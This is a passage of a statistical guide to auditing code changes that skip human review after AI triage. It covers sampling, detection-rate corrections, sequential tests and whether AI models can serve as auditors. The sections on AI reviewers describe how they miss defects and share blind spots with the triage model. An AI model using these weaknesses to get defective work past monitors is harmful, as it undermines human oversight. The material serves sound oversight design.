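A proportional sample would probably not show that the defect rate among logic changes is above 1%. With 50 audits of logic changes, the auditors need to find at least three defects to show this with 95% confidence, and they have a 19% chance of doing so. Neyman's rule assigns 125 audits to the group, which raises the number of defects they need to four and their chance of finding that many to 52%.

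Certifying that a group is within a 1% limit takes about 299 clean audits, so certifying three groups would take nearly 900, or 39 weeks at the present pace. The limits can differ between groups, though. If a defect in documentation or tests costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, review breaks even at a 5% defect rate, so 59 clean audits are enough.

If the company decides separately about each group, 95% confidence for each is reasonable. To claim with 95% confidence that all three groups are within their limits, it would need 408 clean audits per group if each limit is 1%.

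A practical compromise is to keep the proportional sample and add 75 logic changes a quarter, about six a week, for $3,750. The original 299 audits still give a bound of 1% if they are clean. The combined 374 audits include 125 logic changes and give an estimate of the overall rate with a standard error of 0.37 points. The company has to decide in advance which logic audits belong to the original 299. If it draws changes by ticket number, it can use the 50 logic changes with the lowest numbers.

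### Giving each change its own chance of selection

The company can also give each change its own probability of selection instead of forming groups. The probability might rise with the change's risk score, for example. Each defective change found is then weighted by one divided by its probability, so one that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as fifty. The sum of these weights estimates the number of escapes in the pool. The estimate is correct on average, however bad the risk score is, as long as every change has some chance of selection.

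*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) used such weights to estimate how many of 26,279 passages about AI in company filings described AI already in use. A language model classified every passage. Karasan then audited 800 passages drawn at random from 150 groups and weighted each by the inverse of its chance of selection. Karasan also audited another 200 passages, chosen to include likely errors, and each of these counted as a single passage.

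The company could handle the changes that worry its engineers in the same way, instead of leaving them out of the escape rate. The engineers would have to name these changes before the random draw, and the company would have to remove them from the list. Suppose the engineers name ten changes, and audits find two escapes among them. If the random sample puts the rate in the other 7,790 changes at 0.7%, the estimate for the quarter is 2 + 54.5 = 56.5 escapes, or 0.72% of the pool.

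Very small selection probabilities make estimates unreliable. A single defective change that had a 1 in 200 chance of selection adds 2.6 points to the quarter's estimated rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, where they used a small model's uncertainty to choose test questions for a larger one. With individual weights, the estimates were no better than those from simple random samples on any of four benchmarks. The small model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger model. Those questions had a low chance of selection, so they had enormous weights when selected.

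The researchers got better results by sorting the questions into five groups and sampling at random within each. On one benchmark, an approximate Neyman allocation cut the squared error by 16%, compared with 9% for proportional allocation, and five groups did better than two or eight. The method adds a constant to each group's estimated spread so that no group loses nearly all its checks. With that constant, the company's 299 audits would divide into 143, 100 and 56, which is close to a proportional split.

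### Sampling by potential damage

An escape rate counts a broken link and a deleted database equally. Financial auditors face a similar problem, because an error in a $1 million invoice matters more than one in a $50 receipt. With monetary-unit sampling, they treat the accounts as one line of dollars, pick dollars at random, and check the entry each one belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to come up as a $100 one.

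Election auditors have borrowed financial auditors' practice of sampling more heavily where errors could be larger. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) pointed out that election audit laws didn't let samples take into account how large an error each precinct could hold, and that changing this would bring election audits closer to financial ones. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) described an audit in Marin County that drew batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain. The county's software couldn't report vote totals for individual batches, so the auditors had to assume larger possible errors and draw a larger sample.

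For code, the company can set a ceiling on the damage each kind of change could do. Suppose the ceilings are $1,000 for a documentation or test change, $6,000 for a dependency or configuration update, and $15,000 for a logic change. The 600 weekly changes could then do at most $3 million of damage.

| Kind of change | Changes a week | Ceiling | Total at risk | Share of 299 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
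| Documentation and tests | 300 | $1,000 | $300,000 | 30 |
| Dependency and configuration updates | 200 | $6,000 | $1,200,000 | 120 |
| Small logic changes | 100 | $15,000 | $1,500,000 | 149 |

If all 299 draws are clean, the company can be 95% confident that defective changes account for less than 1% of the money at risk, or an average of $30,000 a week. Reviewing all 600 changes would cost the same amount, so a clean sample shows directly that reviewing everything wouldn't pay. The sample is much weaker evidence about the number of escapes, because thirty defective documentation changes a week would also put $30,000 at risk, and the escape rate would be 5%.

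Some changes may be able to do so much damage that the auditors should read all of them. Over the quarter, the company makes 299 draws from $39 million of possible damage, or one for every $130,000. The audit should automatically include any change that could do more damage than that, though such a change perhaps should not have skipped review.

A defect seldom does the maximum damage. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) records the share of each transaction's value that is wrong. In a code audit, a defect that costs $3,000, in a change that could cost at most $15,000, would similarly count as a fifth of a complete failure. The usual formulas for counting defects don't handle fractions, so the paper calculates its bounds with a method based on imaginary bets.

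An imaginary gambler starts with $1 for each possible value of the total error and bets that the value is wrong. After each audit, the gambler gains or loses money depending on how far the weighted result differs from the result expected if that value were right. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore reject every value for which the gambler has reached $20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence range. The range stays valid even if the auditor checks it after every audit and stops as soon as it is narrow enough.

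In simulations where the large transactions were 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones, sampling by size took far fewer audits than sampling uniformly. The researchers also tried sampling by size multiplied by an AI system's guess at how much of the transaction was wrong, which reduced the number of audits further when the guesses were within 10% of the truth. When the quality of the guesses is unknown, the researchers sample by size alone and use the guesses only to adjust the estimate. The amount of adjustment depends on how well the guesses have matched the audits so far.

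A triage's risk score is unlikely to be within 10% of the truth, so the company should ignore the score and divide the sample according to the damage ceiling for each kind of change. Each ceiling must be at least as high as the worst damage that kind of change could do. For example, if a typing error in a documented command could delete a customer's files, a $1,000 ceiling for documentation changes is too low.

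### Batches of near-identical changes

Bots often make the same edit in many places. Adams and colleagues report that Meta lets some of its runbooks merge up to 2,000 changes a day. If a batch of such changes shares one mistake, auditors learn little from the tenth change that they didn't learn from the first. They will still be tempted to read the whole batch, because after the first change the others take only a few minutes each.

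The standard measure of this loss is the design effect, which for batches of m changes is

1 + (m − 1) × r

The correlation r is 0 if defects occur independently within a batch and 1 if each batch is either all good or all bad. For batches of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Auditing all 300 changes in 30 such batches therefore gives about as much information as 107 independent audits. Finding no defects rules out defect rates above roughly 2.8%, compared with 1% for 300 independent audits.

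Reading whole batches may still save time. If the first change takes 45 minutes and the other nine take five minutes each, a batch takes 90 minutes and provides as much information as 3.6 independent audits, which would take 161 minutes. The saving disappears once the correlation within batches exceeds about 0.44, and a clean sample provides no evidence about that correlation. In the worst case, where each batch is either all good or all bad, 30 clean batches rule out only rates of bad changes above 9.5%.

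The design effect doesn't apply to a random draw of individual changes, so the company should keep drawing changes individually to bound the quarter's escape rate. But correlation among changes makes that rate a less reliable guide to the next quarter's rate, which one bad batch could raise sharply.

A bot that produces a large part of the pool should have its own group, so that its share of the audits is fixed in advance. If the bot's edits are supposed to be identical, a program can check that they are, and the auditors can spend their time on the places where the edit is most likely to fail. One clean audit doesn't show that the whole batch is safe, because the same one-line library update may be harmless in 149 services and break the 150th, which still calls a function that the new version has removed.

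## Correcting for defects the auditors miss

An audit comes back clean either because the change has no qualifying defect or because the auditor overlooked one. A clean sample therefore puts an upper limit only on the audited rate. The company has to divide that limit by the detection rate, d, to get an upper limit on the escape rate.

If auditors find half of the defects, 299 clean audits give an upper bound of 1% on the audited rate but only 2% on the escape rate. Lowering the bound on the escape rate to 1% takes 598 clean audits, because the bound on the audited rate must fall to 0.5%.

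| Detection rate | Bound on escape rate, 299 clean audits | Bound with one defect found | Clean audits for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 299 |
| 75% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 398 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 598 |
| 25% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 1,197 |

The company can compare the audited rate with its break-even limit without knowing d, but it needs d to say how many defects are reaching its customers.

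Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that dividing the Clopper-Pearson bound by a known minimum chance of detection preserves its confidence level, provided that every escape has at least that chance of being detected and the auditors' errors on different changes are independent. False alarms only raise the bound, so they can't make it unsafe. The proof doesn't extend to the miss share, because false alarms in the reviewed pool would inflate the count of defects there and make the triage look better than it is.

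A known minimum detection rate is a strong assumption. If an auditor has no chance of recognizing some defects, such as a misapplied tax rule that nobody on the team knows, the minimum is zero and the bound is useless. Dividing by the average detection rate for the escapes in the pool also works, but that average falls whenever the pool gains more escapes that are hard to detect.

### When auditors report defects that aren't there

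In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that both miss sick people and flag healthy ones. It applies equally well to audits. If f is the share of sound changes in which an auditor wrongly reports a defect, the audited rate is

a = e × d + (1 − e) × f

and solving for the escape rate gives

e = (a − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose the true escape rate is 1%, auditors find half of the escapes, and they raise a false alarm on 1% of sound changes. They will report defects in 0.5% + 0.99% = 1.49% of changes, and about two-thirds of those reports will be wrong. The formula recovers the true 1% rate: (1.49% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%) = 1%.

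It recovers that answer only if the company knows f almost exactly. If the company believes f is 0.5%, the same reports give an escape rate of 2%. If it believes f is 1.5%, they give a rate slightly below zero. To estimate f to within half a percentage point, the company would have to audit about 1,500 changes it already knew to be sound.

Even if d and f were known exactly, 299 audits would give an estimate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if auditors made no mistakes. The estimate would be negative in 18% of quarters.

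So the company should eliminate false alarms rather than correct for them. Its auditors must already write down what each defect would break, and other engineers check every reported escape, often by running the code. If this removes all the false alarms, f is zero and the correction is a ÷ d. The detection rate must then cover both the audit and the check, since the engineers who check the reports may wrongly dismiss a real defect.

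Choi and colleagues extend their framework to human error and reach a similar conclusion about unknown error rates. Without further assumptions or repeated checks, one fallible verdict per item generally isn't enough to determine the true rate, however many items people check.

### How many defects people find

In experiments, the share of developers who find a planted defect depends heavily on the defect, and also on whether they expect one. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports that 81% of participants found a textbook security hole, but only 40% found a less familiar kind. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers often missed a well-known and easily detected vulnerability. Many others found it once the researchers told them that the change contained one, a warning that auditors of a mostly clean pool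 don't get.

Routine review may find fewer defects still. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers, and cites a Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues in support. They concluded that reviews there did not find deep errors in logic, and were valuable mainly for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. A 45-minute audit aimed only at serious defects should do better than a routine review, though the study gives no figure for how much.

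In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether a language model's assertions (statements of what a piece of code should do) were correct. They were right 74% of the time when the assertion was correct and 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was incorrect. They were similarly confident in both cases. Poor explanations from the model made them less accurate and more confident.

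Auditors with those error rates would report defects in about 26% of the company's changes that skipped review, and nearly all of the reports would be wrong. Judging an assertion is a different task from auditing a change, so these figures illustrate the risk of false reports but shouldn't be used to estimate how many there would be.

Defects are also harder to spot in complex code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but labeling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also reports its own survey, in which 61.1% of respondents said they demand more evidence for AI-written changes. The labeling result suggests that this stated caution may not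 affect what developers accept.

If auditors miss more defects in complex changes, applying a single detection rate to the whole pool will understate the escape rate for small logic changes, which is already the highest. If auditors detect 40% of the defects in that group, a true escape rate of 3% would be measured as 1.2%.

None of these experiments tested engineers who spend 45 minutes on code they know well, or used changes that had already passed triage, where the remaining defects are probably harder to spot than average. A detection rate of one half is reasonable for planning, but the company should measure its own rate.

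### Planting defects

The most direct way to measure how many defects auditors miss is to give them defects that the company already knows about. An engineer copies old skipped changes and inserts one qualifying defect into each. About three unmarked copies go into the auditors' queue each week, or 40 a quarter. The copies are never merged, and their results don't count toward the escape rate. At $50 each, the copies cost $2,000 a quarter to read.

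If the auditors find 24 of the 40, the estimated detection rate is 60%, and the company can be 95% confident that the rate for defects like these is above 46%. If the 60% were exact, 299 clean audits would limit the escape rate to 1.7%. Allowing for chance in both samples raises that limit. If the company accepts a 2.5% risk of error for each sample, the audited rate could be as high as 1.23% and the detection rate as low as 43%, so the escape rate could be up to 2.8%.

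A dozen planted defects is too few to estimate precisely how many defects auditors miss, even if they find all 12. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, audit 12 defective software packages and 12 sound ones. Each package came with a proof that had passed a checker, but in the defective ones the proof failed to establish what it should have. The model identified all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages, but the 95% intervals for its detection and acceptance rates both run from 75.8% to 100%.

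The planted defects should also be in separate changes. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared four versions of an AI review system on the same eight cases, which were too few to show whether one version detected more than another. One version made 178 claims without an error, but Kwon declined to use the rule of three to bound its error rate because the claims were not independent. For the same reason, the company learns much less from ten defects planted in one change than from ten planted in different changes.

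The weak assumption is that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* planted 48 issues in 12 programs and avoided any that participants would notice very easily, such as a bug that crashes the program. It based the issues on a published classification of what reviewers find in practice. But that classification leaves out the defects reviewers miss, which matter most here.

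The company can get a more realistic detection rate by testing auditors on real bugs that it missed in the past. It gives them the original change, as it stood before anyone knew about the bug, and chooses auditors who don't remember the incident. This sample still leaves out bugs that nobody ever noticed. Testing only with planted defects could make the limit much too low. If auditors find 60% of planted defects but only 30% of real ones, the limit from 299 clean audits is 3.3%, not 1.7%.

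### Comparing what two readers find

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have included most of the fish. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch.

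The quarter's 299 audits are poorly suited to this method because, at an escape rate of 1%, they contain only about three escapes. But the seven reviewed changes that the company mixes into each week's queue get two separate readings without extra work, one from the reviewer and one from an auditor who sees the change as first submitted. Over a year this gives 364 changes, of which about 18 are defective.

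Suppose the ordinary reviewers found qualifying defects in 9 of these changes, the auditors found them in 12, and 6 changes are on both lists. The auditors caught 6 of the 9 that the reviewers caught, which suggests a detection rate of two-thirds. If 12 is two-thirds of the total, there are 18 defective changes. For small counts, statisticians prefer a version named after Chapman:

(9 + 1) × (12 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) − 1 = 17.6

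The two lists together contain 15 different changes, so both readers probably missed two or three more. The estimate is rough because 6 out of 9 is compatible with any detection rate from 30% to 93%.

The method assumes that a defect one reader finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Suppose there are 10 easy defects and 10 hard ones, and each reader finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each reader finds 10 defects, 8.2 of which the other also finds. The calculation gives 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 12 defects, and a detection rate of 82% for each reader, but the true figures are 20 defects and 50%.

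*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture-recapture models by whether they allow for differences between bugs, between testers, or both. The two-reader formula allows for one reader being better than the other, but not for some bugs being harder to find than others. More readers would help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says at least four are needed for suitable estimates.

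False alarms instead raise the estimate, because a defect that doesn't exist will rarely appear on both lists. If one list were complete and correct, and a quarter of the reports on the other were false alarms, the estimated total would be a third too high. The company should therefore settle disputed reports before it compares the lists.

### Waiting for bugs to surface

The company can also look back at the changes its auditors passed to see which ones later needed a bug fix. A technique called SZZ automates much of this search. It takes the lines that a fix altered and uses the version history to find the change that introduced them, as *Between the Commits* (2026) explains. If the auditors passed that change and the bug meets the written standard, they missed a defect.

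This assumes that missed defects are later discovered. In a year, the company audits 1,196 skipped changes, of which about 12 are escapes. If the auditors find 6 and miss 6, and only 3 of the missed ones are discovered within six months, the company will calculate a detection rate of 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, when the true rate is 50%. Tracing also fails if the fix for a forgotten safety check only adds new lines, because there are no old lines to trace.

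All three methods tend to overstate detection. Planted defects are often too easy to find, two readers tend to find the same obvious defects, and some missed defects never surface. The company should use its lowest estimate of the detection rate and publish that rate alongside any escape rate.

### Whether an AI can do the audit

The company could have an AI model review all 7,800 of the quarter's skipped changes for about $940, compared with $14,950 for 299 human audits. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the source for this estimate. It reports that a review by Claude Opus 5.5 on a high effort setting cost about 12 cents in tests.

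LLM reviewers are already excellent on small, self-contained problems. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models from six companies judge short programs against written requirements. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted about as many buggy ones as before.

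AI reviewers do much worse on changes to a large project. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. The best setting, Opus at high effort, caught 30 of the 55 wrong patches (55%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). The smaller Haiku model at low effort caught the fewest wrong patches, 22%. The highest false alarm rate in any setting was 20%.

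Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a system that relies on AI review, so the poor results are against their commercial interest. But the answer key may have been too strict. For 32 of the 55 patches marked wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks, so some of the apparent misses may have been correct approvals.

Farrag ran into the reverse problem, because many programs that the original benchmark labeled correct had real defects. By that benchmark's scoring, the models wrongly rejected 20.3% of correct programs when they also had to explain and fix them. The rate fell to 5.9%, and much of the drop came from correcting the labels. A company that tests an AI auditor should check the disputed answers before counting them as the model's errors.

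Much of the variation seems to depend on what a model can infer from the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step late, every time. For bugs that break a professional convention, such as dividing an insurance premium by 365 when the rule calls for the actual number of days, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. A human auditor who knows insurance has an advantage there, and a better model wouldn't necessarily remove it unless somebody wrote the convention down where the model could read it.

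At the best detection rate in Shen's study and an escape rate of 1%, the AI would flag about 484 of the quarter's 7,800 changes, of which about 43 would be escapes and 441 false alarms. Having engineers read all 484 would cost $24,200 and might well be worthwhile, since each escape costs $5,000. But that would be an extra layer of triage. The 6.2% flag rate itself does little to show whether the escape rate is 0.5% or 2%.

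An AI reviewer that a company already uses in production may be even less suitable, because its makers tuned it to avoid pointless delays. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that drops speculative findings and approves a change that has only a single warning, but an auditor would want to see that warning.

### Shared blind spots

The 55% figure also comes from patches that no AI had triaged. If the model that marked the company's skipped changes low-risk also audits them, it will tend to repeat its earlier judgment. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches a second time, it gave the same verdict on every one. A model judges risk in triage and correctness in an audit, so its two answers needn't match exactly. But an audit by the triage model could easily find almost no defects, whatever the escape rate.

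A different model is safer, though models can share blind spots. Shen and colleagues had all three models review three more patches at all three effort settings, and all 27 reviews approved them. By the corrected answer key, two of the three patches were wrong. These models come from one company, but combining models from different companies can also miss errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) combined reviews from different companies' models, which together matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. Even Monperrus, who wants agents to take over review, lists correlated failures among agents as an open research question.

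The company can test for this problem by giving the AI auditor defective changes that the triage let through in the past. The correction for missed defects should use the auditor's detection rate on those changes.

### Using human audits to correct an AI

A company that knows an AI judge's error rates should in theory be able to correct for them with the Rogan-Gladen formula. Choi and colleagues tested whether this saves human work. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and judge each other's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and answerer. People would have to check some answers to learn each judge's error rates, so the researchers compared that work with checking a random sample of answers without an AI judge.

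On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, using the judge took fewer human checks than a direct audit for only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it took fewer for none. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human checks as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was usually correct, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly everything. The most useful pair, GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker model, cut the human checks by about 31%. Even this comparison is too favorable to the judge, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test it on.

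The result is far worse when defects are rare. With the best detection and false-alarm rates from Shen's study and an escape rate of 1%, Choi's formula gives about 23 times as many human checks as a direct audit would need. At the same detection rate, the AI would save human work only if it raised false alarms on fewer than about one in 400 sound changes.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the two error rates. The AI judges every change in the pool, and people still audit a random sample. The company takes the AI's overall flag rate and subtracts the amount by which the AI overstated the rate in the sample.

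Suppose the AI flags 6.2% of the 7,800 changes. In the random sample of 299, it flags 19 and the auditors find 3 defects. The AI has overstated the sample's rate by 16 ÷ 299, or 5.35 points, so the corrected estimate is 6.2% − 5.35% = 0.85%. This estimate is right on average however bad the AI is, because the random sample shows how far off the AI is on average. But it only estimates the audited rate, because the calculation treats the auditors' verdicts as correct. The company must still divide it by the auditors' detection rate to account for the defects they miss.

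The method is precise only if the AI and the auditors usually agree. In this example, they disagree on about 6% of changes, while the auditors find defects in only 1%. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the company ignored the AI. An improved version, PPI++, gives the AI's verdicts less weight when they are less useful. The best weight here is about 8%, which improves precision as much as 12 extra human audits would. Those audits would cost $600, less than the $940 for the AI. Choi and colleagues also point out that estimating the weight adds uncertainty when there are few human labels, and the auditors here found only three defects.

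If a better AI caught 90% of the defects that auditors find and wrongly flagged only one sound change in 400, the company could get the same precision with about 70% fewer human audits.

Until then, the AI is more useful as a second reader of the 299 changes that people audit anyway. The auditor records a verdict first, because an AI review would steer attention toward the lines it mentions. The AI then reads the same change, and an engineer checks anything new it reports. Each quarter, the AI costs about $36 and engineers check about 19 flags. If the auditors find half of the escapes and the AI independently finds 55%, together they find about 77%, and 299 clean audits limit the escape rate to 1.3% instead of 2%. Shared blind spots would reduce the gain, so the company should measure the combined detection rate with planted defects. It should also keep the auditors' original verdicts to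 compare with the break-even limit, which assumes that an audit finds what an ordinary review would.

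## Tracking the rate and tightening the triage

The 299-audit plan lets the company draw one conclusion a quarter, but 23 results arrive each week, and somebody will look at them as they come in. Waiting until the end of the quarter can leave a broken triage running for three months, while treating every weekly figure as final will lead to far more mistakes than the 95% confidence level suggests. Statisticians and factory inspectors have developed methods that avoid both problems, all of which use the audited rate.

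### Why weekly rechecking breaks the guarantee

Suppose the audited rate is exactly 1%, so any claim that it is below 1% would be false. Each week the company adds 23 audits to its running total, recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound, and declares success the first time the bound falls below 1%. In week 13, after 299 audits, it has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring success, which is the risk it agreed to. But if it has found one defect by then, it carries on and gets another chance in week 21, when one defect in 483 audits would put the bound below 1%. It gets another in week 28 with two defects, and so on.

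Over a year, the chance of at least one false success is 13%, and a company that never stopped checking would be certain to get one eventually. Each bound on its own is too low at most 5% of the time, but stopping at the first good result favors weeks when the bound happens to be low. Weekly checks for proof that the rate is above 1% have the same problem and produce too many false alarms.

One remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the looks. With 52 weekly looks, each gets a risk of about 0.1%, and the company needs 692 clean audits instead of 299. This keeps the total risk within 5% but requires more audits than necessary, because consecutive weeks share most of their data.

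### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test designed for checking the results after every item. The company chooses a good rate and a bad rate, and after each audit it compares how well each rate explains the results so far.

Let the good rate be 0.5% and the bad rate 2%. The company accepts a 5% risk of tightening a triage whose rate is 0.5%, and a 10% risk of accepting one whose rate is 2%. It starts with a score of 1. A defect is four times as likely at the bad rate, so each defect multiplies the score by 4. A clean audit is slightly less likely at the bad rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.98 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.985. The company stops when the score crosses one of two lines:

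- tighten at (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18 or more
- accept at 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.105 or less

If every audit is clean, the score reaches the lower line at the 149th audit. Each defect multiplies the score by 4, so two defects can raise it to at most 16, which is below the 18 needed to tighten the triage. Three defects would raise it to 64 without the reductions from clean audits. With those reductions, the score still reaches 18 if the third defect is found within the first 86 audits.

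| Defects so far | Accept when the total reaches | Tighten if the latest defect came by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 audits | never |
| 1 | 241 | never |
| 2 | 333 | never |
| 3 | 425 | audit 86 |
| 4 | 518 | audit 178 |

A fixed sample with the same two risks would take 462 audits. Wald's test takes about 250 on average if the true rate is 0.5%, and about 220 if it is 2%. It takes the most audits between those rates, averaging about 355 if the rate is 1%.

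The test is also easiest to misread at in-between rates. A triage at exactly 1% passes about two times in three, so a pass doesn't show that the rate is within the company's limit. The test separates good triage from clearly bad triage, so it is most useful in the weeks after a change, when the company mainly wants to know whether something has gone badly wrong.

### Bounds that hold at every look

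A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one calculated after each audit, with at least a 95% chance that all of them are correct. The company can therefore check the bounds or stop auditing at any time.

The imaginary gambler that Shekhar and colleagues use for financial audits can produce one. Here the gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the audited rate is 1% or more. Each clean audit multiplies the gambler's money by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.008, and each defect divides it by five. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

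0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 1.008 = 1

so the game is fair, and at any higher rate the gambler tends to lose. As in the financial audits, $20 is the mark to reach, by a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. If this gambler reaches it, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, however many times it looked.

| Defects found | Audits needed with one planned look | Audits needed when looking every time |
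|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

If the audits find no defects, being able to check the results every week requires 74 more audits, or about three more weeks. To get an upper bound on the defect rate instead of a yes-or-no answer, the company runs a separate gambler against each possible rate and takes the lowest rate at which the gambler has reached $20. After 299 clean audits, that bound is 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for an ordinary bound calculated once.

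The multipliers come from a guess that the true rate is about 0.2%. A bad guess makes the method slower but not less safe, provided the company makes it before the audits start. A bigger limitation is that the calculation combines every result since the first audit. If the triage works well for six months and then breaks, the gambler will have won so much money that it takes many defects to lose it. To notice a sudden change, the company needs a method that gives old results less weight.

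### The cost of noticing late

Suppose a new version of a coding agent raises the audited rate to 3%, so 18 detectable escapes enter the skipped pool each week. The chance that the week's 23 audits include at least one of them is 1 − 0.97²³, or about 50%, so the audit finds nothing in about half the weeks. Finding three defects takes an average of 100 audits, or about 4.3 weeks, during which about 78 detectable escapes merge.

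Reviewing all 600 changes would have cost $30,000 a week and saved $90,000, so each week of delay cost $60,000, and the 4.3-week delay cost about $260,000. Doing 46 audits a week would cost $1,150 more a week and halve the delay, saving about $130,000 each time the defect rate jumps like this. The extra audits pay for themselves if such jumps happen more often than about once every two years. Coding agents and triage models change more often than that, though most updates presumably don't triple the defect rate.

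### CUSUM charts

The company can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, to detect a jump in the defect rate without knowing when it began. Each week, the company adds the number of defects found to a running score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. A score that reaches a set limit triggers an alarm.

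US inspectors use a version of this on food-packing lines. In the *Standards for Condition of Food Containers*, from the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the allowance is the "subgroup tolerance", the number of defects allowed in each small group of containers. The score adds up the defects above that number, and production passes if the total stays within an acceptance limit.

For 23 audits a week, a weekly allowance of one-third of a defect and an alarm at a score of 2 work reasonably well. One defect raises the score from 0 to 0.67, and two clean weeks bring it back to 0. One defect in each of three consecutive weeks raises it to 2 and sets off the alarm. If the score starts at 0, the average results are as follows:

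| Audited rate | Average time to alarm | Detectable escapes merged by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 5 years | about 760 |
| 1% | 44 weeks | 260 |
| 2% | 11 weeks | 130 |
| 3% | 6 weeks | 110 |
| 10% | 1.8 weeks | 110 |

When the defect rate is 3%, the alarm takes six weeks to go off. That is longer than the 4.3 weeks it takes to find three defects, because the score falls in weeks when the audit finds none. In exchange, a triage with a defect rate of half the limit sets off a false alarm only about once in five years.

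The food rules also let a plan start with a score above zero so that the first part of a production run faces about the same standard as the rest. This is a good idea for code too. If the company sets the score to 1 whenever it installs a new triage model, it will notice a 3% rate in 4.3 weeks instead of six. If the triage's rate is 0.5%, the average time to a false alarm shortens by only about 5%.

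### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

An alarm is useful only if the company has decided what to do about it. Factories usually write the response into the sampling plan. Harold Dodge, who devised lot sampling with Harry Romig, also designed a plan for production lines where items arrive one by one and there are no lots to accept or refuse. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes the steps:

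1. Inspect every item until i in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the items.
3. When an inspected item is defective, go back to step 1.

For code, inspection is a human review. With i at 100 and f at 5%, the company reviews every change until 100 in a row are clean, and then one in 20. If p is the audited rate, the share of changes it reviews in the long run is

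f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)

The formula comes from the average lengths of the two phases. At a defect rate of 1%, the company needs about 173 reviews to get 100 clean ones in a row. It then starts sampling, and on average reviews 100 of the next 2,000 changes before it finds a defect. In total, it reviews 273 of 2,173 changes, or 12.6%.

| Audited rate | Changes in a full-review phase | Changes in a sampling phase | Share reviewed |
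|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 20,000 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 173 | 2,000 | 12.6% |
| 3% | 668 | 667 | 52.5% |

These are long-run averages. Mayureesawan simulated production lines of different lengths and found that the formula for the share inspected was a very good approximation for runs of at least 2,000 items. The company merges 2,000 changes without human review in a little over three weeks.

The plan is attractive because it limits the damage without requiring an estimate of the defect rate. As defects become more common, reviewers read more changes and remove more defects. If they fix every defect they find before the merge and the incoming defect rate is steady, on average at most 1.5% of changes reach customers with a detectable defect, however high that rate is. Raising i to 152 lowers that ceiling to 1%.

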